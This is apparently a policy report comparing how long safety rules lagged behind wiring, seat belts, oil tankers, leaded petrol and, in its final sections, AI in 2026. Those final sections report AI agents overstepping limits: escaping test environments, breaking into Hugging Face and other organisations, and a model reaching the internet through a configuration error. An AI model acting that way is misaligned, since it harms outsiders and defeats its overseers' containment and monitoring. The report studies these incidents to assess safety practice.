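Rules for electrical wiring came much earlier in the technology's history. In 1881 the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, published instructions for safe installation. New York's first large central power station opened the following year. *The 'Old AI'* (Clarke and Cooke, 2022) reports that insurers charged less to cover buildings that followed the rules and used approved products. British electrical engineers produced their own fire rules in 1882.

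Insurers had a direct interest in safe wiring because they paid for fire damage. They could act without a new law by refusing to cover badly wired buildings. But their approach was inconsistent, with several competing codes in use by the mid-1890s. Insurers, engineers and electrical companies combined these codes into the National Electrical Code in 1897. A testing laboratory that insurers supported published its first list of approved fittings in 1898.

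A New York law of 1884 ordered companies to bury their overhead wires, but the companies resisted, partly through court injunctions. In 1889 a repairman died in a tangle of wires above a lunchtime crowd in Manhattan. Clarke and Cooke describe the burial of the city's wires as a response to such deaths, but the deaths led the city to enforce a rule it already had. Clarke and Cooke are not historians and warn that their account probably contains an important error, so its details need checking elsewhere.

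Competitors also used the fear of accidents. Thomas Edison's company, which sold direct current, argued for a ban on its rivals' alternating current. Gas companies promoted gas lamps as safer than electric ones, even though gas lamps caused more fires and deaths. Both efforts failed, but either could have led to a safety rule that made people less safe.

It is hard to judge from fire records how well the wiring codes worked. As more buildings got electricity, more fires started in wiring, even if the codes made each installation safer. The codes also applied mainly to new installations, so old wiring stayed in the walls.

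### Seat belts

Cars were in wide use in the United States by about 1920, and people knew that crashes killed. For decades, though, safety campaigns concentrated on careless drivers and bad roads. Doctors and engineers did not generally accept until the 1950s that car makers should protect people during a crash. Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin developed the three-point belt, which crosses the lap and chest. Volvo began fitting it in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the patent for free.

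*Unsafe at Any Algorithm*, an essay on how industries respond to safety rules, appears to mistake Volvo's 1959 decision to fit front seat belts in new cars for a Swedish law. The US Congress passed a car safety act in 1966, less than a year after Ralph Nader, in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, accused General Motors of knowingly selling dangerous cars. Federal rules required belts in new American cars from 1968.

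Most Americans did not wear seat belts, so from the 1974 model year regulators required a device that stopped a car from starting until the people in front had fastened theirs. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement within about a year. The Australian state of Victoria had made wearing belts compulsory in December 1970. New York became the first American state to do so in 1984, 25 years after Volvo introduced the three-point belt.

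American road deaths fell from 5.5 per 100 million vehicle-miles in 1967 to 3.4 in 1977, according to figures that Langlois and colleagues reproduce. Seat belts can explain little of this decline. About 14 percent of drivers wore them in the early 1980s, and the federal road safety agency estimates that a three-point belt cuts a front-seat car occupant's risk of death by about 45 percent. At those rates, belts would have prevented about 6 percent of front-seat deaths, whereas the overall death rate fell by 39 percent. Other rules for new cars, lower speed limits after 1974 and better roads probably did more. The death rate had also fallen by two thirds between the mid-1920s and 1957, before any of these rules.

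The effects of seat belt laws are clearer. Britain made wearing belts in front seats compulsory in January 1983, and wearing rates rose immediately. The statisticians Andrew Harvey and James Durbin estimated that the number of drivers killed or seriously injured fell by 23 percent. The geographer John Adams had predicted that belted drivers would take more risks and endanger people outside the car. Harvey and Durbin found some rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but it was too uncertain to settle whether he was right.

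### The length of each lag

The table gives approximate dates for each stage. The first two columns depend most on judgement.

| Case | Wide use | Hazard accepted | Workable remedy | Compulsory or in general use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger steamboats, US | 1820 | 1824 | 1850 | 1852 |
| Factory boilers, Massachusetts | 1850 | 1866 | 1866 | 1907 |
| Freight brakes and couplers, US | 1850 | 1880 | 1887 | 1900 |
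| Building wiring, US | 1890 | 1881 | 1881 | 1897 |
| Seat belts, US | 1920 | 1955 | 1959 | 1968 (fitted), 1984 (first state to require wearing) |

The longest delay came at different stages in different cases. It took 26 years to find a remedy for steamboats, and 41 years to pass a law requiring one for factory boilers. For railways and cars, the longest delay was in people accepting that the industry was responsible for fixing the hazard. The steamboat result depends on what counts as a remedy. If the remedy is dated from the Franklin Institute's 1836 report, it took 12 years to find and another 16 to be adopted. More research would have helped steamboat passengers in the 1820s but would have done little for factory workers in the 1890s.

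### Rules that came early

The United States had safety rules for nuclear power before its first full-scale nuclear power station began operating in December 1957. An act of 1946 kept reactors in government hands, and an act of 1954 let private companies own them only with a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. People did not need an accident to recognise the hazard, because the technology came from a weapons programme. Insurers would not cover the full cost of a major accident, so in 1957 Congress capped what a company would have to pay.

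Those early rules came before nuclear power was in wide use, but they had gaps. The commission promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. Its reviews concentrated on the accident experts expected, the sudden break of a large pipe. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a small valve stuck open instead, and operators who misread their instruments shut off much of the cooling water. Regulators then put much more emphasis on training and control-room design.

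Biologists acted even earlier on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The first experiments were in 1972 and 1973. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to pause certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. They matched precautions to the estimated risk, from ordinary laboratory practice up to sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for research it funded.

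The feared accidents did not happen, and the institutes relaxed the guidelines from the late 1970s. Human insulin, the first drug made this way, went on sale in 1982, so the pause did not hold the field back for long. No one can say whether the precautions prevented harm or whether there was little to prevent. Asilomar had unusual advantages. Few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public grants, and the meeting left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering people. But the guidelines did not bind private companies.

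Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, known as the Red Flag Act, is the usual example of a rule that came too early. According to Lindsey, it limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament was thinking of steam engines weighing up to 14 tons, some of which had already caused deaths on narrow roads. Railway companies and carriage operators also lobbied for the limits. One member objected that slow engines would block traffic more than fast ones, and suggested ten miles an hour for London.

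An amendment dropped the flag as a national rule in 1878, not in 1896 as Lindsey says. Somebody still had to walk ahead of the vehicle, but the amendment reduced the distance to 20 yards. The 1896 act freed light vehicles from the walker requirement and raised the speed limit to 14 miles an hour.

The evidence that these laws caused Britain's late start in making cars is thin. Many writers make the claim, but Lindsey expressly declines to prove it. Karl Benz patented his petrol car in 1886, so for their first 21 years the laws had no petrol cars to hold back, though they may well have discouraged lighter steam vehicles in that time. They could have delayed petrol cars for at most ten years, from 1886 to 1896, when cars were rare everywhere. The United States had no national law of this kind, and its car industry also began in earnest only in the late 1890s. Testing the claim would require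 comparing British investment and patents with those of similar countries before and after 1896.

### How the explanations fare

Ogburn's order of events fits steamboats, factory boilers, railways and cars, but not wiring, nuclear power or recombinant DNA. Those exceptions are consistent with his theory, because he accepted that people could prepare in advance with enough planning. A more serious problem is that cultural lag does not explain how long a delay will last. Germany and Austria passed workers' compensation laws in the 1880s and Britain in the 1890s, while American courts were still striking down state compensation laws in 1911. The machines were similar in all these countries, so the difference must have come mainly from politics and law.

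The Red Flag Act suggests that lawmakers can also be slow to remove a safety rule. Parliament wrote it for heavy steam engines and kept much of it for a decade after much lighter vehicles appeared. Ogburn's idea covers this delay quite well, since the law no longer suited the machines.

Collingridge's dilemma is more useful for explaining which changes are hard. By the end of the 1830s, nearly all boats on the western rivers used the same high-pressure engine, so the ban Congress had considered in 1824 would have meant replacing most of the fleet. Railway couplers were similarly costly to change because every company had to switch. But pressure tests, locked valves and seat belts could be added to technologies already in wide use. The dilemma therefore seems to exaggerate how hard late control is when a safety measure can be added without a redesign.

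Collingridge's dilemma also exaggerates how little people know about a technology's hazards early on. Physicists and biologists foresaw serious hazards before their technologies were in wide use, and fire insurers recognised the danger of bad wiring almost immediately. Their knowledge was incomplete, as Three Mile Island showed for reactors, and the Asilomar precautions may have been stricter than necessary. The biologists could correct that easily because funders can relax a guideline much faster than anyone can rebuild a fleet of reactors. This is close to Collingridge's own advice to keep decisions reversible.

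The idea that law is slower than invention fits these cases worst. Congress passed the 1838 act 73 days after the *Moselle* exploded, and the 1852 act 33 days after the steamboat *Henry Clay* burned on the Hudson. Both acts built on bills it had debated for years, and the long delay was in deciding to act. The cases also do not show longer lags for technologies that spread faster. National guidelines for recombinant DNA came about four years after the first experiment, while cars took decades to spread and seat belts became compulsory only after about half a century.

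Who bears the losses may explain more than any of the three. Insurers paid for electrical fires and wrote rules at once. Workers bore most of the losses from coupling accidents and factory explosions, and employers could usually defeat them in court. Rules for steamboats, whose passengers included wealthy and prominent people, came decades before rules for factories. This explanation is drawn from these same cases, so it needs to be tested on others. Hartford is also a partial exception. It paid for explosions from 1866 and had good reason to inspect boilers, but it had no power over owners who chose not to insure.

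### How the choice of cases affects the result

The mix of early and late cases in this section cannot show how often safety rules lag in general, because the cases are all famous. The histories of boilers, couplers and seat belts are well known largely because many people died before the rules arrived. Suppose that 50 of 100 technologies get safety rules early and 50 get them late, and that a famous disaster happens with 10 percent of the early group and 60 percent of the late group. A historian who studies only the disasters will have 35 cases, 30 of them late, so rules will seem to come late 86 percent of the time when the true figure is 50 percent. Adding nuclear power, Asilomar and the Red Flag Act does not correct this bias, because they are famous too, as examples of caution.

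Selection also affects how each case is told, because histories of regulation tend to pair each law with the disaster before it, which makes the disaster look like the cause. Langlois and colleagues' figures imply 16 explosions on the western rivers in 1852, more than one a month, so Congress could hardly have passed a law that year without an explosion shortly before it. Disasters that produced no law, such as the one near Memphis in 1830, are better evidence, and they suggest that a disaster alone was not enough to produce one.

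Comparing countries can sometimes reveal a success that would otherwise go unnoticed. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors prescribed for morning sickness, was on sale in 46 countries by 1960. Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration repeatedly refused to approve it without better safety data, and the United States largely escaped the birth defects that affected 10,000 or more children elsewhere. Without the evidence from other countries, her refusal would look like needless delay.

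Her authority came from a 1938 law that required companies to provide evidence that a drug was safe before selling it. Congress had passed the law after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans in 1937. The rule was 22 years early for thalidomide but late for the earlier medicine. Even a fair sample of cases would therefore give different answers about whether safety rules lag, depending on whether each case was an individual product or a whole technology.

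## Counts of how long protection takes to reach equipment in use

The wiring codes and the 1968 seat belt rule applied mainly to new equipment. Older buildings and cars could stay unprotected until they wore out or their owners had to change them, so the uptake lag can continue long after a law takes effect.

Unprotected equipment remains hazardous for as long as it stays in use. Suppose 1,000 old machines injure ten people a year, and a new law makes later machines half as dangerous. If 1,000 new machines replace the old ones, injuries fall to five a year. If the old machines stay in use alongside the new ones (layering), injuries rise to 15 a year, even though the average machine is safer.

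### Safety features in American cars

Some of the best counts are for cars. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a non-profit funded by American car insurers, published *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* in 2024. For each model and year, the institute recorded whether a feature was standard, optional or unavailable, then matched this to the number of such vehicles on the road from 1976 to 2023. For most optional features, it used 13 manufacturers' records of individual cars to estimate how many buyers had paid for the feature.

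To predict later years, the institute assumed that sales would grow by 0.7 percent a year. It also assumed that cars of each age would leave the road at about the same rate as in the past 30 years, with the rate falling slightly for each new model year. It then fitted an S-shaped curve to the past figures and extended it.

The table shows electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, and front automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a crash is about to happen.

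| | Stability control | Automatic emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| First model year | 1995 | 2006 |
| Standard for new vehicles | Federal rule, September 2011 | Voluntary pledge, September 2022 |
| Share of registered vehicles in 2023 | 80% | 28% |
| Predicted year for 95% | 2034 | 2045 |
| Years from first sale to 95% | 39 | 39 |
| Years from rule or pledge to 95% | 23 | 23 |

The figures for stability control are slightly too high, because they include every vehicle for which it was an option, whether or not the buyer chose it.

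Both features took about 16 years to go from first sale to nearly all new vehicles, and should take another 23 to reach 95 percent of vehicles on the road. Rear cameras, which federal rules have required since 2018, have almost the same figures, at 16 and 22 years. The second stage is about as long for all three features because it depends mainly on how long cars last. *New Safety Tech Takes Decades to Hit Entire Car Market* (2012) roughly estimates that even a feature that was standard from its first day would need at least 24 years to reach every vehicle, since the United States had about 240 million registered vehicles and about 10 million new cars were sold each year.

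A rule for new cars can therefore shorten only the first stage. If regulators had required stability control in 1995, it might have reached 95 percent of vehicles in about 2018 rather than 2034, although manufacturers may not have been ready to fit it to every car.

The pledge on automatic braking worked about as quickly as the federal rules. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Reports Vehicle Manufacturers Fulfilled Autonomous Braking Pledge* (2024) says that all 20 participating carmakers fitted automatic braking to more than 95 percent of their light vehicles, with five reaching that level only in the final year. This is limited evidence for voluntary pledges in general, because the federal road safety agency had helped to negotiate this one, which gave carmakers reason to expect a rule if they failed.

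The predicted dates have also moved later. Canadian Underwriter's *Advances in auto safety technology take 30 years to spread* (2012) reports a forecast by the institute that stability control would reach 95 percent in 2029, five years sooner than in the 2024 forecast. One likely reason is that Americans are keeping their cars longer. The National Safety Council, an American safety charity, puts the average age of a passenger vehicle at 12.8 years, about 10 percent higher than a decade earlier.

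These counts do not measure how much safer the roads are. Antilock brakes were among the fastest features to spread, though no law required them, but as of 2012 researchers had not shown that they saved many lives. Drivers can also switch some features off. *ADAS and Automated Driving* (Moore, 2025), a set of slides from the institute, reports that lane-keeping systems were on in 51 percent of the cars checked at dealerships in 2018 and 87 percent in 2024. Front crash prevention was on in 93 percent both times.

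In his or her slides, Moore credits automatic braking with a 50 percent reduction in crashes, apparently meaning the front-to-rear crashes it targets, and assumes that 32.4 percent of vehicles have it. If those vehicles are driven an average amount, automatic braking prevents only about 16 percent of such crashes across the fleet.

### Single-hull oil tankers

Lawmakers can extend protection to old equipment by making owners rebuild or retire it. In 1989 the single-hulled tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled oil along the coast. The U.S. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required double hulls. A double hull has two layers of steel, with a space between them, separating the oil from the sea.

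Existing ships had deadlines that depended on their age and size. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises American law, gives an age limit of 23 years for single-hull ships of 30,000 tons or more, and 28 years if they had a double bottom or double sides. Whatever their age, single-hull ships had to leave American trade by 2010, and those with a double bottom or double sides by 2015. But the act let single-hull tankers keep using deepwater ports and offshore transfer zones until 2015. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) notes that the act banned old tankers from American trade without forcing them to retire, so their owners could send them to other countries, which would then bear the risk.

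The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its own rule in 1992. IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers* explains that larger tankers ordered after 6 July 1993 needed a double hull or an approved alternative, while existing ships could run until they were up to 30 years old. A ship ordered just before that date and delivered in 1996 could have stayed in service until 2026. The IMO phased the rule in because shipyards could not convert every tanker at once without badly disrupting trade.

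Two more wrecks shortened the timetable. The *Erika* sank off France in December 1999, and in 2001 the IMO adopted a stricter schedule with a final date of 2015. The *Prestige* sank off Spain in November 2002. The European Union responded by barring single-hull tankers from carrying heavy oil to or from its ports, starting in October 2003 (European Parliament, *Double hull or equivalent design requirements for oil tankers*, 2003). According to *The Development of the MARPOL and EU Regulations*, a thesis on the phase-out, the EU then pressed the IMO to adopt its faster schedule. In December 2003 the IMO agreed to retire the oldest designs in 2005 and most others by 2010. For the youngest ships, this cut up to 16 years from the original limit.

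The IMO's compromise also included exceptions. Oil & Gas Journal's *Single-hull phaseout accelerated in IMO compromise* reports that the country where a ship was registered could let it operate until 2015 or until it was 25 years old, whichever came first, if it passed a stricter inspection. Other countries could still refuse it entry to their ports. PortNews' *3% of tanker fleet will still be single hulled after 2010* names Panama, Liberia, Japan and Singapore among the countries that allowed extensions.

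The number of old ships fell quickly as the deadline approached. PortNews reports that the number of single-hull very large crude carriers, one of the biggest classes of tanker, fell from 96 in January 2009 to 36 in 2010, or from 19 to 7 percent of the class. The figures for all tankers are less reliable. The forecast of 3 percent after 2010 came with an estimate of 46 million tons of carrying capacity, which implies a world fleet of about 1.5 billion tons. Oil & Gas Journal's figures imply only about 300 million tons in 2003, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong.

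*A Final Farewell to Single-Hull Oil Tankers* (Helton, 2014) notes that the last ships to lose access to American waters in 2015 were at the end of their working lives. The 25-year phase-out removed those ships hardly sooner than age would have.

Restricting how owners use old equipment can work sooner than retiring it. The ban on heavy oil stopped single-hull ships from carrying some of the most damaging cargoes while still letting them carry others. Inspections can also reach every ship within a few years, but their effectiveness depends on how well people carry them out. IMO's *Tanker safety* says tankers over five years old have had enhanced inspections since 1995. But French and Maltese investigators found that corrosion, poor maintenance and inadequate surveys contributed to the loss of the *Erika* in 1999.

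### Leaded petrol

Drivers burn petrol within weeks of buying it, so a ban on leaded petrol does not have to wait for old stock to wear out. Even so, about half a century passed between the first national limits in the early 1970s and the last country giving it up in 2021.

Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in 1922 because it made engines run better. An early warning came in 1924, when workers at a Standard Oil refinery had convulsions, dozens went to hospital and five died (Africanews, 2021). But nearly all petrol still contained lead in the 1970s.

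Older cars slowed the switch to unleaded petrol in rich countries. Most new American cars had catalytic converters from 1975, and lead ruins a converter, so their owners had to buy unleaded petrol. Owners of older cars could keep buying leaded. The Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder's *Leaded gasoline says a final farewell in Algeria, the world's last holdout* (2021) says American filling stations commonly sold both until the end of the 1980s. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) says most high-income countries had banned leaded petrol by the 1980s, but two of the largest markets banned it later, the United States in 1996 (for road vehicles) and the European Union in 2000.

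In 2002, when UNEP and its partners started a campaign against leaded petrol, 117 countries still used it. The campaign offered technical advice, publicised the health risks and helped to upgrade refineries, while local oil dealers and lead producers resisted. Sub-Saharan Africa had stopped using leaded petrol by 2006. According to Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*, most of Asia and the Pacific followed by 2007. A few countries took another 14 years. Several of them, including Afghanistan, Iraq and Yemen, had been at war, which may have delayed them more than the technical difficulty did.

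Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. Its government announced the change in June 2021 and expected sales to continue until the end of the year, but supplies ran out in July. Individual countries could therefore switch quickly once they had unleaded fuel and decided to use it. As with hybrid corn, the worldwide change was slow largely because some places started late. Small piston-engined aircraft still use leaded fuel.

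### A model of unprotected use

A simple calculation, made for this report and not previously published, shows how the speed of adoption affects the amount of unprotected use. It assumes that use of a technology follows a logistic curve with slope k and that protection follows the same curve L years later, so both level off at the final level of use.

Each unit of use then goes unprotected for L years, so total unprotected use is L times the final level of use, however fast people adopt the technology. If 1,000 machines are eventually in use and L is ten years, the total is 10,000 machine-years without protection, whether adoption takes five years or 40.

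Speed does change how much unprotected use there is at one time. The gap between the curves is widest halfway between their midpoints. At that moment, as shares of the final level,

use = 1 / (1 + e^(−kL/2)) and protected use = 1 / (1 + e^(kL/2)).

Subtracting protection from use gives the unprotected share, which peaks at tanh(kL/4). Tanh is a standard function that here rises from zero towards one. If the takeover time and the lag L are both ten years, use has reached 90 percent at the peak and protection 10 percent, so the unprotected share is 80 percent. The table gives results for other takeover times with the same lag.

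| Takeover time | Peak unprotected use, as a share of final use | Years with unprotected use above 10% of final use |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 27% | 40 |
| 20 years | 50% | 29 |
| 10 years | 80% | 20 |
| 5 years | 98% | 15 |

When a new technology takes 40 years to take over, a modest amount of use is unprotected for a long time, whereas when it takes five years, almost everyone is using it before protection has properly begun. If each hour of unprotected use is equally dangerous, the total harm is the same in both cases. Shortening the lag by a year also prevents the same amount of harm in both, but with fast adoption more of that benefit comes within a few years.

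The lag may be longer than ten years when protection comes only with new equipment. Seventeen years after automatic braking was first sold, only 28 percent of American vehicles had it.

The weakest part of the model is the assumption that the lag stays the same at every speed. Fast adoption might shorten the recognition lag, because accidents accumulate sooner. Suppose people recognise a hazard once cumulative use equals one year of use at the final level. With a 40-year takeover, recognition comes about 22 years after use reaches 1 percent, compared with about six years for a five-year takeover. At that point, use is at 10 percent of its final level in the slow case and 58 percent in the fast one. In this example, faster adoption brings earlier recognition but leaves more equipment to fix.

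### What the model leaves out

The model has a single hazard that never changes. This is less reasonable for products that change every year than for tankers, where a double hull did much the same job in 2010 as in 1992. If a technology gains a new hazard every five years and each takes ten years to fix, two hazards remain unfixed at any time, and protection never catches up. Protection can also come early, if manufacturers remove a hazard for other reasons before any rule requires it.

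The model also treats harm as ending when protection arrives. Lead from petrol is still in soil and dust, and children whose brains it damaged did not recover when filling stations switched to unleaded fuel. Timing also matters when harm is permanent. A rare fault that can affect every unprotected machine on the same day does far more damage when 98 percent of eventual use is unprotected than when 27 percent is, even though the two cases have equal totals in the model.

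Software can shorten the lag by changing equipment that people already own. Hyundai and Kia had sold some cars without electronic immobilisers, which stop thieves from starting an engine without the right key. In February 2023 the companies began offering owners a software upgrade, and CollisionWeek reports the institute's finding that it cut theft rates by more than half. Owners had to take their cars to a dealer, which made the upgrade slower than a remote update.

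Remote updates can remove most of the wait for old equipment to wear out if the remedy needs no new parts. An update cannot give an old car automatic braking if the car has no radar or camera. Somebody also has to recognise the hazard and find a remedy before an update can be sent. A faulty update can also reach every machine at once, whereas a bad batch of brakes affects only the cars fitted with them.

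How quickly a fix reaches AI users depends largely on where the software runs. A company that keeps a chatbot on its own servers can fix it for every user within hours. But people who have downloaded a model to their own computers can keep running it without the fix for as long as they want, because the company can't change their copies.

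## Policies, incidents and laws on AI safety, dated against deployment

AI developers can often repair a model on their own servers within hours, but only once they notice the fault. In 2026 two leading developers learned that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The same developers had put some protections in place before a model went on sale, so their safety practices have not consistently lagged behind deployment.

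The table gives dates for general-purpose models, newer models that are good enough at hacking to be dangerous, and agents that act outside the limits people set for them. General-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

| Matter | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
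| | July 2024 | The EU publishes its AI Act |
| | August 2025 | EU duties for model makers begin |
| | August 2026 | The EU gains the power to fine model makers |
| Cyber capability | February 2026 | OpenAI launches the first model it treats as "High" risk |
| | September 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" and releases it with limits two days later |
| Agents outside their limits | April 2026 | Anthropic's misconfigured tests begin to reach outside systems |
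| | July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack an outside company; Anthropic discloses its own incidents |
| | August 2026 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| | September 2026 | A model gets onto the internet and OpenAI pauses again |
| | October 2026 | OpenAI resumes training |
| Duties still to come | January 2027 | New York's and Illinois's laws take effect |
| | December 2027 | EU rules for high-risk uses begin |
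| | 2028 | Illinois's independent audits begin |
| | August 2028 | EU rules for high-risk AI inside products begin |

### European rules

The European Commission proposed an AI law in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the proposal sorted AI systems by risk, and lawmakers later added a chapter on general-purpose models. They published the finished act 19 months after ChatGPT's release. Since August 2025, model makers have had to keep technical documents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). These duties began 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission's power to fine model makers began after 44 months.

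The rules for high-risk systems were part of the original proposal, but they will apply last. They cover uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and AI inside products such as medical devices and lifts. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for those uses by 16 months, to December 2027, and the rules for AI inside products by a year, to August 2028.

Missing technical standards were one of the main reasons for the postponement. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, 41 months after the request. Most of this delay was a remedy lag, in the sense used for boilers and brakes. Lawmakers had accepted by 2021 that hiring software could harm people, but nobody had written down what a safe version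 had to do.

Old systems will also stay outside the rules for a while, as old cars and tankers did. Legal 500 notes that a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities are treated more strictly. Companies therefore have some reason to launch before December 2027.

Since 2 December 2026, the amending law has also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Makers of older image and text generators had to start marking their output as artificial on the same date, four months after the makers of new ones.

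### American state laws

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law as of September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), but three states had passed laws on frontier AI. California's took effect in January 2026, 37 months after ChatGPT's release. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's law take effect in January 2027, 49 months after the release, though Illinois's independent audits do not begin until 2028.

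The New York law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Its heaviest duties apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and report on each new model before or when they release it. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) adds that these companies must send the state a quarterly summary of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. New York opened its registration website on 10 November 2026. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

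New York will require developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). New York's limit is 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The 72 hours start only when the company decides that an incident has happened, or learns enough to believe one has. The rule can therefore shorten the time between discovery and disclosure but not the time before discovery, which was the longer delay in some of the cases below.

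The penalties are small for companies of this size. The fine can be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, or at most 0.2 and 0.6 percent of revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold. The EU can fine a company up to 7 percent of its worldwide revenue for using AI in ways that the EU AI Act prohibits.

### Limits on cyber capability

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy on dangerous capabilities. The 2025 version required safeguards before release for models rated High, and also during development for models rated Critical. OpenAI first treated a launch as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It described the rating as a precaution in the model's safety document.

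The Critical rating came seven months later. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached that level, and it paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet tighter controls. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, named Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model, and the release began two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

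Customers therefore never had unrestricted access, which is evidence against the view that safety practices simply lag behind deployment. These limits existed on the first day of sale, whereas seat belts reached most cars decades after cars were common. However, OpenAI's staff used Astra before it was rated, and some of that work must not have met the tighter controls, since it was paused.

The time gained by restricting a model helps only if defenders use it. Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, shows how they can fail to. Its developers corrected an error in the source code in February 2026 without realising that attackers could exploit it, and they did not issue a new version. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the weakness while testing its own defences, and that the developers released updated versions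 only after OpenAI told them about it. The fix had existed for months before anyone recognised the danger, and users needed only an ordinary software release to get it.

### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well a large group of agents could hack, in an environment meant to keep them away from real systems. Some of the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

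Anthropic's incidents took longer to come to light. On 30 July, the company said that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The incidents went back to April, so at least three months passed before the first was disclosed. OpenAI has since reviewed its models' activity more widely and told over 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. That figure does not measure how serious each case was.

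These cases are the best evidence for a safety lag in AI, because the harm had reached outsiders before the developers knew of it. Unusually, though, the precautions came before the harm. Both companies had accepted that agents might attack real systems, so they tried to isolate the tests, but the isolation failed and nobody noticed in time. Three Mile Island is a closer comparison than steamboats, since reactors also had early rules with gaps.

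Another failure followed in September, when one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the training run and then set teams of agents to search for other ways out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that agents had found unknown flaws in open-source software and faulty settings in its own services, and that they had escaped their environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI also said it had found no easy route that agents could use without its monitors noticing.

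### Pauses, a shelved release and a withdrawn pledge

Developers responded to the July incidents within weeks. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The September escape led to an 11-day pause at OpenAI, which lasted until 1 October. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* counts it as the company's second pause in three months.

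At the end of September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks. Few of the older technologies in this history have a comparable case of a company withdrawing a product before sale over a hazard found in its own tests. The decision fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that safety slows AI's spread where mistakes are serious.

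The delay was short, however. *AI #196*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter on AI, mentions the release of version 6.2 on 26 November, so customers waited at most about eight weeks longer for a new Astra. The later release does not by itself show that OpenAI had solved the problem. A developer that makes a new version every couple of months can shelve one with little loss, so this kind of caution is easier than withdrawing a ship or an aircraft.

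In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards for its models. It dropped this pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The three-part lag used for older technologies does not account for a protection that a company adopts early and later withdraws. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in a close race, where such a promise matters most, though it still paused some training six months later. Railway companies had a similar problem with couplers until a law set one deadline for all of them. *AI #197* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written a second essay on slowing the most advanced AI work, which sets out what legislation should include.

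### How METR's task horizon works

A year's delay matters more if the technology changes a lot in that year. METR's task horizon is a rough way to account for this. METR finds out how long skilled people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks, then has an AI model attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed more often at short tasks than at long ones. METR fits a curve to the results, and the task horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50 percent chance of success.

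A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds at about half of the test tasks that take a person two hours. The model may finish in minutes, and it may fail at many two-hour jobs unlike those in the test. The horizon for 80 percent success is much shorter.

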